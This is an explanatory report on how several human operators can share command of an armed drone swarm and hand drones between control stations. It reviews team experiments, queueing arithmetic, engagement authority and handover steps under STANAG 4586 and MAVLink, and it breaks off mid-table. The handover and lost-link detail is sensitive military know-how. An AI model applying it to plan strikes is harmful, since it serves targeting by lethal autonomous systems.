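# Shared command and handover of a drone swarm among several operators

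## What does it mean for several operators to command one drone swarm?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group. Armed forces are developing swarms to search wide areas, overwhelm air defences and strike many targets at once. Several people can share command of a swarm, although most descriptions include only one commander. They may command it at the same time, dividing the tasks or the drones among themselves, or they may take turns, with one control station handing the drones over to another mid-mission. Either way, each drone needs a rule for whose orders to follow, and anyone who later investigates a strike needs to know who was giving the orders.

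There is little public evidence on passing a whole armed swarm between crews, and much of the reasoning about it is based on single drones, simulated robot teams and crewed aviation. The fullest public accounts of how swarms work today come from Ukraine, but they concern small groups of drones and rely largely on what one software company has told reporters.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

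Experts have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines it as robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively" towards a goal. The study notes that some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others want at least forty. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (GAO, 2023), a short guide from the US Government Accountability Office, puts the minimum at three and allows for thousands.

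Size is a poor test of whether a group of drones is a swarm. Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, but an external computer commanded every one of them. Three drones that decide among themselves which one will attack are closer to a swarm than that show was.

Some people in the field define a swarm more strictly. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports the definition used by Serhii Kupriienko, head of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates groups of drones. He defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has information about all the others, there is no leader, and no single loss can disable the group. Much of what newspapers call swarming doesn't meet this definition. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, instead describes current technology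 as "single operator, multi-platform" and says that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

That claim is probably compatible with Swarmer's reported total of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, because the total counts missions flown with the software rather than swarm attacks, and the groups are small. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times. Operations typically involved three drones, though other units had launched up to eight and tests had reached 25. The looser definition is good enough for questions of shared command, because two operators can give conflicting commands to three drones as easily as to a much larger group.

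### Ordering a group instead of flying each drone

A pilot who flies one drone by remote control steers it continuously, usually while watching its video. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said that most uncrewed vehicles of the time worked this way and predicted that people would move to commanding at the mission level. An operator might order a swarm to search an area or guard a line, for example, and the drones' software plans the routes and divides the tasks among the drones.

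Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, distinguish two ways for one person to direct a squad of ground robots. In "sequencing", the controller gives each robot its own task in turn and then adjusts the timing between tasks. In the "playbook" method, the controller picks a ready-made group plan, fills in details such as the location, and tells the whole squad to carry it out. The two methods are easy to combine, since a controller can start the squad on a group plan and then give one robot a different task.

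People need time to get used to this change. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed, because the drones chose their own paths as they flew. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead.

Designs also differ in whether an order goes to one lead drone, to several "squad leaders", or to every drone at once by broadcast. A new control station may only need to take over the lead drone if that drone relays everything, but when every drone receives orders directly, each one has to be notified that the station has changed. In some designs, if the lead drone is lost, the drone with the lowest tail number replaces it, while the people and stations in charge stay the same.

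Kupriienko has said that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that intervention becomes impossible with a swarm. In Swarmer's own system, however, the operator selects the target area and then authorises an attack once the drones have identified a target, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Kupriienko's remark therefore more plausibly means that nobody can correct the movements of individual drones fast enough to help. A person can still decide whether to attack and set the area and limits of the mission, and one operator passes these responsibilities to the next. Without them, changing operators during a mission would be nearly pointless, since the new operator could do nothing.

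### Control, engagement authority and command

Three kinds of authority are easy to confuse, partly because one soldier with a single small drone may seem to have all three.

*Technical control* is the power to make a drone do something. An *operator* is a person who gives orders to drones through a *control station*, the equipment on the ground or in a vehicle or aircraft that sends those orders. The *holder of control* is the station whose orders a drone accepts at a given moment. *Engagement authority* is the right to approve the use of force against a target. *Command* of the unit that owns the drones is a separate, standing authority to assign the unit its missions, lend out its equipment and take it back.

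Suppose a reconnaissance battalion lends twelve drones to a neighbouring infantry company for one night. The battalion commander still commands the unit that owns the drones and decides when the loan ends. A sergeant in one of the company's vehicles runs the control station, and the drones accept orders only from that station. An officer at brigade headquarters has engagement authority, which is the power to approve an attack. If the swarm finds what looks like a rocket launcher, the sergeant can move the drones closer but needs the officer's approval to attack. The battalion commander can neither move the drones nor approve an attack.

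If the sergeant passes the drones to a second vehicle at 1:00, only the holder of control changes. If the brigade officer approved the strike at 12:55, switching the radio link does not determine whether that approval still stands for the new crew, who may not have heard of it.

Military doctrine allows this kind of split. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli collect definitions from NATO and the European Union in which a commander's control can extend to organisations "not normally under his command". They also argue that decisions about force involve many more people than the one who releases the weapon. For example, an analyst who proposes one target and leaves out another narrows the commander's choices.

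The point at which a human gives approval also varies. The drone writer David Hambling described to Forces News a system in which a human commander reviews what the reconnaissance drones have found and picks the valid targets, which the attack drones then divide among themselves. Kupriienko describes a looser arrangement, modelled on what soldiers call a kill box. Someone assigns ten drones to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment within a set area, and remains responsible for making sure that no civilians are there. That person approves a place and a type of target before anyone has seen the target, and may be off duty by the time a drone strikes.

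### Why one operator may not be enough

Workload is the obvious reason to share a swarm among several operators, though the kind of work has changed. RUSI cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and puts today's figure at 100. Flying the drones is therefore no longer the bottleneck, but judging what they find may well be. A hundred drones searching a town could report a dozen possible targets within a minute, and if a person has to look at each before approving an attack, a better autopilot does not shorten the queue. The operator may also have other work. Young and Kott, writing about squads of three to ten ground robots, expected the controller to be a soldier on foot who was still fighting alongside the platoon and could give the robots only limited attention.

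Crew members may also have specialised roles. According to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Swarmer's software cut the crew for a drone mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. The system still needed these three roles even though it was built to need as few people as possible. The published accounts don't make clear whether all three people send orders to the drones or whether two of them prepare what the third sends, so this is better evidence for specialised roles than for several operators in the strict sense.

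Radio range is a reason to pass control mainly on longer missions, when the swarm flies out of range of its first station and a second one is closer to the target. RUSI notes that high-definition video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, and crews then need a relay on another drone or on the ground. But newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more, and most drone engagements in Ukraine take place well within that distance.

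A mission can also last longer than one person can work. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping a single Predator, a large US surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. That estimate covers only one aircraft, and it is a better guide to large, long-endurance drones or robots left on guard than to small battery-powered quadcopters, which land long before their pilots tire. Young and Kott give the example of a platoon that clears a building, leaves a few robots to watch it and moves on to the next one. If the watch runs into the following day, or the platoon moves out of radio contact, somebody else will have to take over the robots.

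A shift change does not always transfer control to another station. If one operator replaces another at the same console, the drones keep accepting orders from the same station. The new operator still needs to know what the drones are doing, and a log that lists stations without operators' names would not show the change.

The last reason is geography. Armed forces divide ground and airspace between units, partly to avoid firing on their own side, and a swarm chasing a moving target may cross from one unit's area into another's. The unit in the new area is more likely to know where its own troops are. Air traffic controllers have long handed aircraft to one another in a similar way as they pass from sector to sector. But an airliner keeps the same pilots throughout, while a handover between drone control stations also changes who is flying the drone.

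### The aim of one operator for many drones

Many programmes are instead moving towards fewer people. The clearest current example is the US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy. Companies were to build software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles from any manufacturer. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language rather than by "clicking through menus", and called the human "the ethical decision maker".

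On 19 November 2026 the US Department of War announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's description of one operator directing a mixed fleet across several domains, with less workload. The department will not publish results until the contest ends, so no public figures yet support the official's description of a lighter workload.

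If the software works as intended, it will ease the workload and perhaps combine some of the specialised jobs. Control may still have to pass between operators during a flight, because operators tire, swarms may cross unit boundaries, and control stations can break down or come under fire. Each handover also carries more risk when one operator directs fifty drones, because a mistake can affect all fifty instead of the one drone that a single pilot would fly.

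More autonomy could, however, make a change of operator rarer, because drones that need few orders can finish a task without any station in contact. The kill box works roughly this way. But if the situation changes and someone wants to call off the attack, it matters a great deal which station the drones will still accept orders from.

Nothing in the November announcement concerns passing a fleet from one operator to another. The programme may still help, because software that works with any maker's vehicles would remove one practical obstacle, which is that the second operator's station may be unable to communicate with the first operator's drones. This obstacle is real enough that the US Army asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate, as Ceder (2026) reported in October in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused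 on autonomy*.

### Sharing at the same time and taking turns

When several operators command a swarm simultaneously, they need a way to share control. In *division by function*, each operator handles one kind of task for the whole swarm. For example, one searches and another strikes. In *division by subgroup*, each operator commands some of the drones for all tasks. In a *shared pool*, any operator may give orders to any drone. Researchers have compared such arrangements mainly with simulated robots.

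A *handover* is the transfer of control of one or more drones from one station to another during a mission. Ideally, exactly one station controls each drone before and after the transfer. Armed forces have more experience handing over single drones than swarms.

A mission can combine shared command with handover. For example, two operators may each run half a swarm, and one may then pass their half to a third operator. Because each drone has its own holder of control, a swarm can also be partway through a handover, with some drones on the new station and the rest on the old one. A *lost link*, meaning a break in the radio connection between a drone and its holder of control, is especially hard to handle at that point. If the radio fails when seven of twelve drones have switched, the swarm has two holders of control, and neither operator may realise it.

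## How should operators divide a swarm among themselves?

Two operators who share a swarm can waste its time by both sending a drone to the same target, or by each ignoring a target because the other seems to be handling it. Any division of the swarm is partly an attempt to prevent these mistakes without overloading one operator while another is idle.

Most experiments on the question took place in university laboratories, where students directed simulated vehicles on search and rescue missions. Two research groups used small physical ground robots. One experiment tested military officers, though they commanded simulated ships, aircraft and infantry instead of drones. Nobody appears to have published a comparison in which soldiers commanded an armed swarm.

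### By function or by subgroup

The most direct comparison comes from *Modeling Multiple Human Operators in the Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (Mekdeci, 2009), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of ten three-person teams. Each person had a control station and three of the team's nine simulated vehicles. During a trial, sixteen unidentified contacts appeared on the map. An operator first had to send a scout vehicle to each contact and identify it from an aerial picture. The team then sent a rescue vehicle to drop aid packages if the contact was friendly, or a tactical vehicle to destroy it if it was hostile. Mekdeci measured the average time from a contact's appearance until the team had finished with it.

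In the division by function, one operator had all three scouts, another had the rescue vehicles and a third had the tactical vehicles. In the division by subgroup, each operator had one vehicle of each type and could deal with a contact from start to finish. Mekdeci also varied when contacts appeared. In half the trials a new contact appeared every 30 seconds, and in the other half they came in two bursts, centred 75 and 225 seconds into the trial. Every team worked under all four combinations of division and timing.

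Teams divided by function were faster overall, but they were slower when contacts came in bursts than when they came steadily, probably because every contact had to pass through the one scout operator before anyone else could finish with it. Subgroup teams took about as long either way.

In the trials with bursts, the subgroup teams caught up, and Mekdeci found no significant difference between the two arrangements. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, who later reanalysed the data, describe the subgroup teams in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* as "performing better with erratic arrival", but nothing in the original paper shows that they outperformed the other teams.

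The printed statistics are also faulty. For the overall effect of team structure, Mekdeci gives an F value of 1.484 and a p-value below 0.01. An F value compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and in an experiment of this size 1.484 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24, which is very weak evidence of a difference. For the interaction between structure and timing, the paper gives an F value of 10.47 and a p-value of 0.04, but the p-value should be about 0.004. The reanalysis repeats both errors. A misplaced decimal point in each pair would explain them, since an F value of 14.84 does give a p-value below 0.01, but that is a guess. The interaction is significant on either reading, but the claim that function teams were faster overall deserves less confidence.

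Gao and colleagues checked the logs to find out why the subgroup teams had been slow. Two operators tried to work on the same contact 3.40 times per trial on average in subgroup teams, and never in function teams. Two vehicles headed for the same contact 16.65 times per trial in subgroup teams and 9.75 times in function teams. Some of the cases in function teams may have been sensible, because the rules let a team send a rescue or tactical vehicle before the scout had finished.

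In one episode, the team had enough vehicles for the work but wasted some because its members didn't know who was doing what. An operator known as Charlie sent vehicles towards four contacts that teammates had already claimed. All three of Charlie's vehicles and two of Bravo's ended up idle, while Alpha had none to spare and another contact had no vehicle on its way.

Teams that sent more chat messages left contacts waiting for less time before sending a vehicle, although this is only a correlation. Function teams also sent messages, even though their roles made it unnecessary in theory. Mekdeci's computer model of the teams had assumed that function teams would not communicate, and when contacts arrived steadily, it predicted faster times than the real teams achieved. The predictions matched the real times once the model included the time they spent on messages and on watching each other's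 vehicles.

Function teams avoided clashes largely because each vehicle in the simulation could do only one job. Dividing the jobs therefore also divided the vehicles, and no operator could interfere with another's job. In a swarm of identical drones that can both search and strike, the search operator and the strike operator may want the same drone at the same moment. Division by function would then have many of the problems of a shared pool.

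### Which surprises a subgroup can handle

A study of military officers found a somewhat different pattern. In *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* (Hocevar, 2000), 36 officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School worked in teams of six on a simulated landing to capture a port and an airport. Each team tried two command structures. One divided forces largely by function, so commanders needed each other for most major tasks. The other gave each commander most of what their own tasks required, which resembles division by subgroup.

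Mission scores averaged 92.2 per cent for the subgroup structure and 89.8 for the functional one, but with only six teams the difference could easily be due to chance. Observers rated the subgroup structure significantly higher, at 5.98 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale. The functional structure scored higher on the scenario's four unrehearsed tasks, such as protecting the rescue of an aircrew downed in hostile waters, with 90.8 per cent against 86.0, but this difference was not significant either.

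If these weak tendencies are real, they seem to contradict the MIT result, in which subgroups coped well with uncertainty, but the two experiments used different kinds of surprise. At MIT only the timing was unpredictable, and any operator in a subgroup team could deal with any contact alone. Hocevar designed each unexpected task to need the combined forces of at least two or three commanders. A subgroup can probably cope with a surprise when its own drones are enough, but it is less well placed when it needs a neighbour's drones, especially if the two operators have rarely worked together.

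### Showing what teammates have claimed

Many of the mistakes in the subgroup teams came from missing information, and a better display can supply some of it. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested 72 students in 24 teams of three, all divided by subgroup. In the basic version, operators could see their teammates' vehicles only by pressing a button. The researchers then added two aids. One turned a contact white and shrank it on the map as soon as anybody sent a vehicle to it. The other was a separate list of unclaimed contacts. Each team tried the basic display, each aid alone and both together.

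| Display | Average time to finish a contact | Chat messages | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 292 seconds | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Claimed contacts turn white and shrink | 277 seconds | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both aids | 242 seconds | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams finished contacts 17 per cent faster than with the basic display. They also sent far fewer messages, although in the earlier experiment the teams that talked more had left fewer contacts waiting. These findings are compatible because most of the messages that disappeared had told teammates what the sender was doing, which the display now showed.

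The white icons reduced clashes between operators, while the list alone barely did. Yet average times were shorter with the list than with the icons, so duplicated work was probably not the only thing slowing the teams down. Participants found the list most useful for noticing new contacts and checking for forgotten ones, and the icons helped less with these tasks. Turning an icon white also hid the contact's type.

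This experiment cannot show whether a subgroup team with good displays would outperform a function team. It included no function teams, and its participants used smaller screens and took longer on each task than those in the earlier experiment.

Adding more information to the screen can also hurt performance. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Bolstad and Endsley in which a simplified shared display improved team performance, while full copies of teammates' screens raised workload and lowered performance. An operator mostly needs to know which targets teammates have already taken.

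For an armed swarm, "taken" would need a more careful definition. A colleague may have claimed a target to look at it, or may already have approval to strike it, and a single white icon would not show which. The display also depends on the link between control stations. If a claim arrives ten seconds late, the target will seem free to both operators for those ten seconds.

### When fixed roles leave somebody idle

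Division by function has the same weakness as an assembly line, because an operator has to wait when their stage has no work. Patel and Pinciroli (2019) observed this in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, with 28 students working in pairs. Each pair used eight physical ground robots to build a simple structure by pushing two objects into place.

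With fixed roles, one operator moved the objects to roughly the right area and the other positioned them precisely. In the alternative, effectively a shared pool, either operator could direct any robot or object, and the newest order applied if two conflicted. Fixed roles divided the work very unequally. The test result implies that in all fourteen pairs one role required more interaction than the other, and the operator handling transport had long periods with little to do. When pairs could share freely, they usually worked in parallel, and whoever finished first helped the other. Of the 28 participants, 25 preferred sharing freely.

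The median time to finish was 7.93 minutes with free sharing and 10.63 minutes with fixed roles, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies that ten of the fourteen pairs were faster under one arrangement and four under the other.

The comparison is also confounded, because operators with fixed roles could give only one kind of order, either moving objects or moving individual robots, while those who shared roles could give both. Patel and Pinciroli argue that this hardly mattered, because the pairs who shared roles chose the same kind of order for each stage anyway. That is plausible, but a cleaner experiment would have given everyone the same controls and changed only the roles.

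Function teams did well at MIT because sixteen contacts kept coming, so there was usually something for each role to do. In Patel and Pinciroli's building task, each pair had only two objects, so the placement operator had nothing to place at the start and the transport operator had nothing to move at the end. A swarm that searches a large area and finds targets steadily is more like the MIT case, while a raid on two known targets is more like the building task.

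### Sharing every drone

The main argument for a shared pool comes from queueing theory. Suppose that drones need an operator's attention at random moments, that each request takes an average of 30 seconds to handle, and that each of two operators is busy half the time. If each operator serves only their own drones, the average wait before an operator starts on a request is 30 seconds. If both serve one common queue, the average wait is 10 seconds, because a request no longer waits for one operator while the other is free.

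More generally, if each operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, pooling multiplies the average wait by ρ/(1 + ρ), which is always less than one half. When both operators are busy 80 per cent of the time, the wait falls from 120 seconds to about 53. These figures assume that service times follow an exponential distribution and that both operators are equally quick. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) cites a 1981 proof that a common queue beats separate ones under such conditions.

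The formula also assumes that picking up a request takes no time, which is doubtful. An operator who switches to an unfamiliar drone has to work out where it is, what it is looking at and whether the other operator is already dealing with it. In the 30-second example, pooling saves 20 seconds of waiting per request, so a little confusion could cancel the gain.

*Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of operators who had twelve simulated robots each with pairs who shared all 24. The robots explored a building while the operators watched the camera feeds for victims and marked the victims' locations on a map. The study also compared robots that planned their own routes with robots that needed an operator to set their route. Gao and colleagues report that the study found no significant difference in performance between shared and assigned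 robots, and slightly lower workload when operators shared.

Pairs of operators who were given a shared pool of robots did not always share control of it. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2010), in *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams*, identified three strategies: some pairs jointly controlled all the robots, some split the robots between them, and some used a mixture, with one person in charge and the other assisting.

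In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), Wang, Lewis and Chien examined 30 pairs of operators who had not been told whether to control the robots jointly or split them into subgroups. They found that the choice depended on how much the robots could do alone. When the robots planned their own routes, eight of fifteen pairs used joint control and three split the robots. When the operators had to set the routes, three pairs used joint control and nine split the robots.

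Pairs who controlled the robots jointly found more victims, and marked them more accurately, than pairs who divided the robots between them. But the pairs chose their own strategies, and most joint-control pairs had the self-navigating robots, which covered more ground and led to more finds whatever the strategy. After accounting for robot type, joint control still had a modest advantage in victims found per square metre (p = 0.042). Sharing control therefore probably has some benefit, but the raw comparison exaggerates it.

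Joint-control pairs also left unmarked more of the victims who appeared on their robots' cameras. The same confound applies here, since pairs with self-navigating robots missed about 70 appearances per session and pairs who set the routes missed about 43. Operators deleted nearly half of the marks they made in the shared pools, against about 16 per cent when each had dedicated robots. Some of the deleted marks were presumably duplicates rather than errors, but for anyone who wants to arm a pool, the deletion rate is more worrying than the missed victims because a strike cannot be undone.

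In a similar experiment with 24 pairs of people, MIT researchers Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli gave half the pairs a shared pool of 24 robots and the other half 12 robots per person (*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, 2012). The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed, wrong marks or area explored. The pairs with a shared pool talked for about three minutes of each 25-minute session, compared with less than one minute for the other pairs, and spent less time steering robots by hand.

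Pool operators reported lower workload, especially less effort and frustration. The effect was small. The printed statistics also imply that the analysis treated all 144 ratings as independent, although they came from 48 people who each gave three. The reported p-value of 0.042 therefore overstates the evidence.

### Helping each other, or leaving it to the other

If work is lighter in a shared pool, one possible reason is *backup behaviour*, in which an operator who has time takes over work from one who is struggling. Gao and colleagues inferred this from two results. In pairs that shared a pool, the partner who felt busier had a lower workload than their counterpart in pairs with fixed halves, and the two partners differed more in how many victims they found. This would happen if the better searcher did more of the searching and so relieved the weaker one.

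Unequal results could also come from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people may feel less obliged to do a job when it belongs to everyone. This concerns attention, not legal responsibility for a strike. If one partner had made less effort, however, the other would probably have reported a heavier load, and the highest workload within a pair was lower in the pools. Backup behaviour fits the results better, although the case for it would be stronger if the researchers had recorded people helping each other.

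These experiments provide much less evidence of diffusion of responsibility than the frequent warnings about it suggest. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) warn that operators of shared robots may suffer from it. They cite the 2010 Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon paper, but its abstract reports a result in favour of operators who shared authority. Miyauchi and colleagues did not test a shared pool.

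Gao and colleagues examined the risk of slacking in a computer model. They programmed one simulated operator to take occasional five-second breaks when idle and ignore new requests during them. When requests came evenly from both halves of the robot team, giving each operator a fixed half balanced the work better than having them share a pool. When most requests came from one half, the pool was better despite the lazy operator. The model shows how much slacking would matter, but it can't show whether real operators slack, because the researchers programmed the slacking themselves.

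A direct test of slacking would count the targets that both operators could see but neither dealt with, and compare that with the number missed under fixed assignment. The MIT experiment came closest and found no significant difference in missed victims. However, both operators knew researchers were watching, and each session lasted only 25 minutes. Operators seem more likely to slack off hours into a quiet patrol.

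In an armed swarm, the riskier form of this problem may be that two operators who can both see a target each assume the other has checked for civilians nearby. A second observer can help by noticing what the first missed, but only if both keep looking. Naming one person to make the check for each target would avoid relying on both operators to do it.

### Lending drones between subgroups

Subgroups need not stay fixed throughout a mission. Two operators can each command their own drones and lend some when the other needs them. Miyauchi and colleagues tested this with 52 people in 26 pairs. Each operator drove a simulated leader robot around an arena four metres square, and twenty worker robots followed the two leaders. Tasks appeared at random places, and each required between one and twelve workers to gather there for up to 30 seconds. Pairs scored one point for each worker that a completed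 task required.

Every pair did one ten-minute trial with lending and one without. When lending was possible, an operator could press a button to send workers to the other leader. Without lending, the two operators could still do a large task together, but both had to bring their groups to the same place. Fourteen pairs could talk throughout. Operators in the other twelve communicated only through the interface and did not know who their partners were.

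Lending did not raise scores. Pairs averaged about 97 points with it and 103 without it, but the difference was not significant. Robots travelled about 7 per cent less when pairs could lend, and the two groups stayed much further apart, at 1.45 metres on average compared with 0.98. Operators reported slightly higher workload with lending, but this difference was also not quite significant. Being able to talk had a clearer effect, raising scores by about eight points.

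One possible reason extra flexibility did not help is that the software kept the two groups connected by turning some workers into a chain of relays between them. When the groups spread out, the chain needed more workers, which left fewer for tasks. Operators also lost time waiting for borrowed workers to arrive. The best pairs mostly chose tasks that suited the workers they already had, so they needed to borrow less.

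Both drawbacks could apply to drones. The first would affect a swarm that relays its own radio signals, and the second any swarm spread over several kilometres. The benefit of travelling shorter distances is less certain to carry over. Miyauchi and colleagues use distance as a stand-in for energy, which is reasonable for wheeled robots that stop when they wait. A quadcopter still uses a lot of power while hovering, so a loan that replaces flying with hovering may save little energy.

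Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues then demonstrated the system on physical robots in *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2025). Two operators completed five tasks in 2 minutes and 29 seconds, lending each other robots when necessary. An overhead camera tracked every robot, and a central server passed messages between them over Wi-Fi. This was a single demonstration, with no trial without lending for comparison. It showed that the method can run on physical robots in a room where the software always has the location of everything.

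The new paper also reports that in one team from the earlier simulation, an operator with more robots took the large tasks while the other moved around doing small ones. Several of the highest-scoring pairs in that simulation who could not talk tried to anticipate what their partners would need. Operators who start with equal subgroups may therefore come to specialise, much as some pairs with a shared pool ended up splitting the robots. People who write rules for sharing a swarm can expect crews to adapt them.

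### How far do results from students apply to soldiers?

Some findings should carry over because they follow from how the work is organised. If only one operator can send orders to a drone, another operator cannot redirect it by mistake. Marking claimed targets should reduce duplicated work among soldiers for the same reason it did among students. The sizes of the effects, such as the 17 per cent gain measured in a video game, are much less reliable and are not a sound basis for planning a crew.

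One reason for caution is that training could matter more than the choice between function and subgroup, at least for crews that stay together. Participants in Mekdeci's experiment had about 40 minutes of training, and most teams did worst in their first trial whatever the arrangement. Hocevar saw a similar improvement among officers, whose average time on defensive tasks that needed several commanders fell from 479 seconds in the first trial to 279 in the second, a much larger change than any produced by switching command structure. Soldiers who train together for months might learn to avoid most of the clashes that slowed the student teams.

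Participants in the MIT simulation destroyed hostile contacts, but they identified them by solving a simple picture puzzle and needed no one else's approval to attack. In an armed swarm, the officer with engagement authority may already be the bottleneck. A faster way of dividing the drones would then only lengthen the queue of attacks awaiting that officer's approval, and perhaps add pressure to hurry.

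The experiments also measure success by speed and the number of targets found, which suits rescue work better than strikes. An arrangement that finds more targets but also more false ones might be worth using when a false target means a wasted trip by a rescue vehicle, but much less so when it means an attack on the wrong people.

Finally, the experiments included no enemy interference, such as jamming the links between stations or putting an operator out of action. A function team that lost its only strike operator would be unable to strike, even with every drone intact. A subgroup team that lost one of three operators would lose the use of a third of its drones but could still do every kind of task. In a shared pool, the remaining operators could carry on with all the drones if they could keep up. These outcomes are inferred from how the teams are arranged, not observed, but they are a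 strong reason to avoid having only one person trained for each function.

### Choosing an arrangement

Dividing a swarm by function suits specialised drones and a steady flow of work through each stage. The MIT results support it when contacts arrive regularly, though the reservation about the printed statistics applies. It is a poor fit when work comes in bursts, or when a mission is so short that one role is always waiting for another.

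A shared pool makes most sense for two operators with highly autonomous drones, uneven work and a display that shows every claim at once. It is harder to recommend for larger crews. The number of working relationships rises from one between two people to fifteen among six, and Gao and colleagues expect coordination to become more difficult as teams grow. None of the pool experiments described here had more than two operators. A pool also depends on constant contact between the stations, which an enemy would try to break.

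For most armed swarms, dividing the drones by subgroup is probably the better starting point, because each operator can continue alone if the link to the others fails, and it is clear which operator is responsible for each drone at any moment. The MIT subgroup teams clashed so often partly because all three operators were picking contacts from the same map. Giving each operator a separate area would prevent many of those clashes, but an operator whose area turned out to be empty would have idle drones.

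Operators can remedy that by lending each other drones. If the infantry company with twelve borrowed drones gave six to each of two operators, and all the targets turned up on the eastern side, the western operator could send three across. A few large loans would be more sensible than continual lending, because every loan takes flying time and attention. The pairs in Miyauchi and colleagues' simulation lent about 24 robots per ten-minute trial, or one every 25 seconds. With armed drones and two control stations, each of those loans would be a handover.

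## How does control of a drone pass from one station to another?

When one operator lends a drone to another, or a crew in a different vehicle takes over a mission, the drone has to change whose orders it accepts. Two published standards describe how a single drone can do this: STANAG 4586, which NATO wrote so that allies could operate each other's drones, and MAVLink, an open set of messages that many small drones use. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent procedure for a whole armed swarm, so conclusions about swarms have to come from arithmetic and general knowledge of computer networks.

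### The steps of a normal handover

Suppose the sergeant with the twelve borrowed drones wants to pass one of them to a second vehicle. The two crews agree by voice which drone it is and when to switch. Then:

1. The second station connects to the drone and monitors it. Its crew can see the drone's position, battery level and perhaps its video, but the drone does not yet accept their orders.
2. The second operator requests control.
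3. The sergeant agrees.
4. The drone changes the holder it recognises. It now accepts orders from the second station and rejects the sergeant's.
5. Both stations receive confirmation, and the second operator starts giving orders.

Control changes inside the drone at the fourth step, regardless of what the two operators have said to each other. The sergeant's screen may still show the old arrangement for a moment afterwards. The drone rejects any order the sergeant sends in that moment, which is fairly harmless. It is worse if the sergeant agrees to the handover, switches off the station and drives away before the confirmation arrives. If the transfer then fails, the drone still recognises a station that is no longer there. The first crew should therefore stay connected until they see the confirmation.

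The monitoring step lets the second crew check that their radio link works while the first crew still controls the drone. If the video freezes or the position is missing, they can call off the handover, and the first crew keeps control.

The second and third steps can also happen in reverse order. A holder who expects a handover can give permission in advance, and the drone then grants the request as soon as it arrives. This is faster, but the holder no longer chooses the exact moment, which matters if the drone is halfway through an attack run.

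### Overlapping the links or breaking one first

A drone's radio link can be transferred without control of the drone, and vice versa. NATO's definition of handover covers transferring control of the drone, control of its payload and its data link, in any combination.

Engineers can arrange the links in two ways. In "make before break", the second station connects before the first disconnects, so the drone is in contact with both for a while. In "break before make", the first link ends before the second begins. Designers of mobile phone networks have the same choice for when a caller moves from one mast to the next.

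The five steps above rely on overlapping links. The drone always has a working link, and if the second station fails, the first can keep control. But both stations have to be within range at the same time, and the drone needs a radio that can maintain two connections. Overlap also means more transmissions, which use radio capacity and give an enemy more to detect. For a swarm of 24 drones, it could mean 24 extra links at once.

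Disconnecting from the first station before connecting to the second suits a drone that has one simple radio or an antenna that can point at only one station at a time. It also suits two stations on opposite sides of a mountain, where no point on the route is in range of both. Nobody can give the drone an order between the two connections. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 200 metres in an eight-second gap, so it needs instructions beforehand, such as to circle where it is. The second crew also takes over without having tested the link or watched the video.

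When the links overlap, the drone can be in contact with both stations while accepting orders from only one.

A drone can also have two good links and no holder. *Multi GCS protocol*, a 2024 draft of a guide for MAVLink, describes two ways a holder can respond to a request for control. If the holder permits a takeover, it remains the holder until the new one replaces it. If it releases control instead, the drone has no holder until the second station asks again. The draft states that a release might sometimes be desirable but gives no example. For an armed drone, the better default is probably to overlap the links wherever the radios allow it and switch control in a single step, so that the drone always has exactly one holder.

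### NATO's five levels of control

NATO developed STANAG 4586 because its members had bought drones separately, and most used their own data links and message formats. One country's control station usually could not operate another country's drone. The standard defines common messages between the station and the drone and sorts what a station may do into five "levels of interoperability".

The meaning of the levels has changed. *Interoperability Levels*, an older slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists, presents levels 3 to 5 as cumulative, with each level including the one below. In Edition 3 of the standard, the levels are independent.

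| Level | In Edition 3, the station can | On the older slide, the station can |
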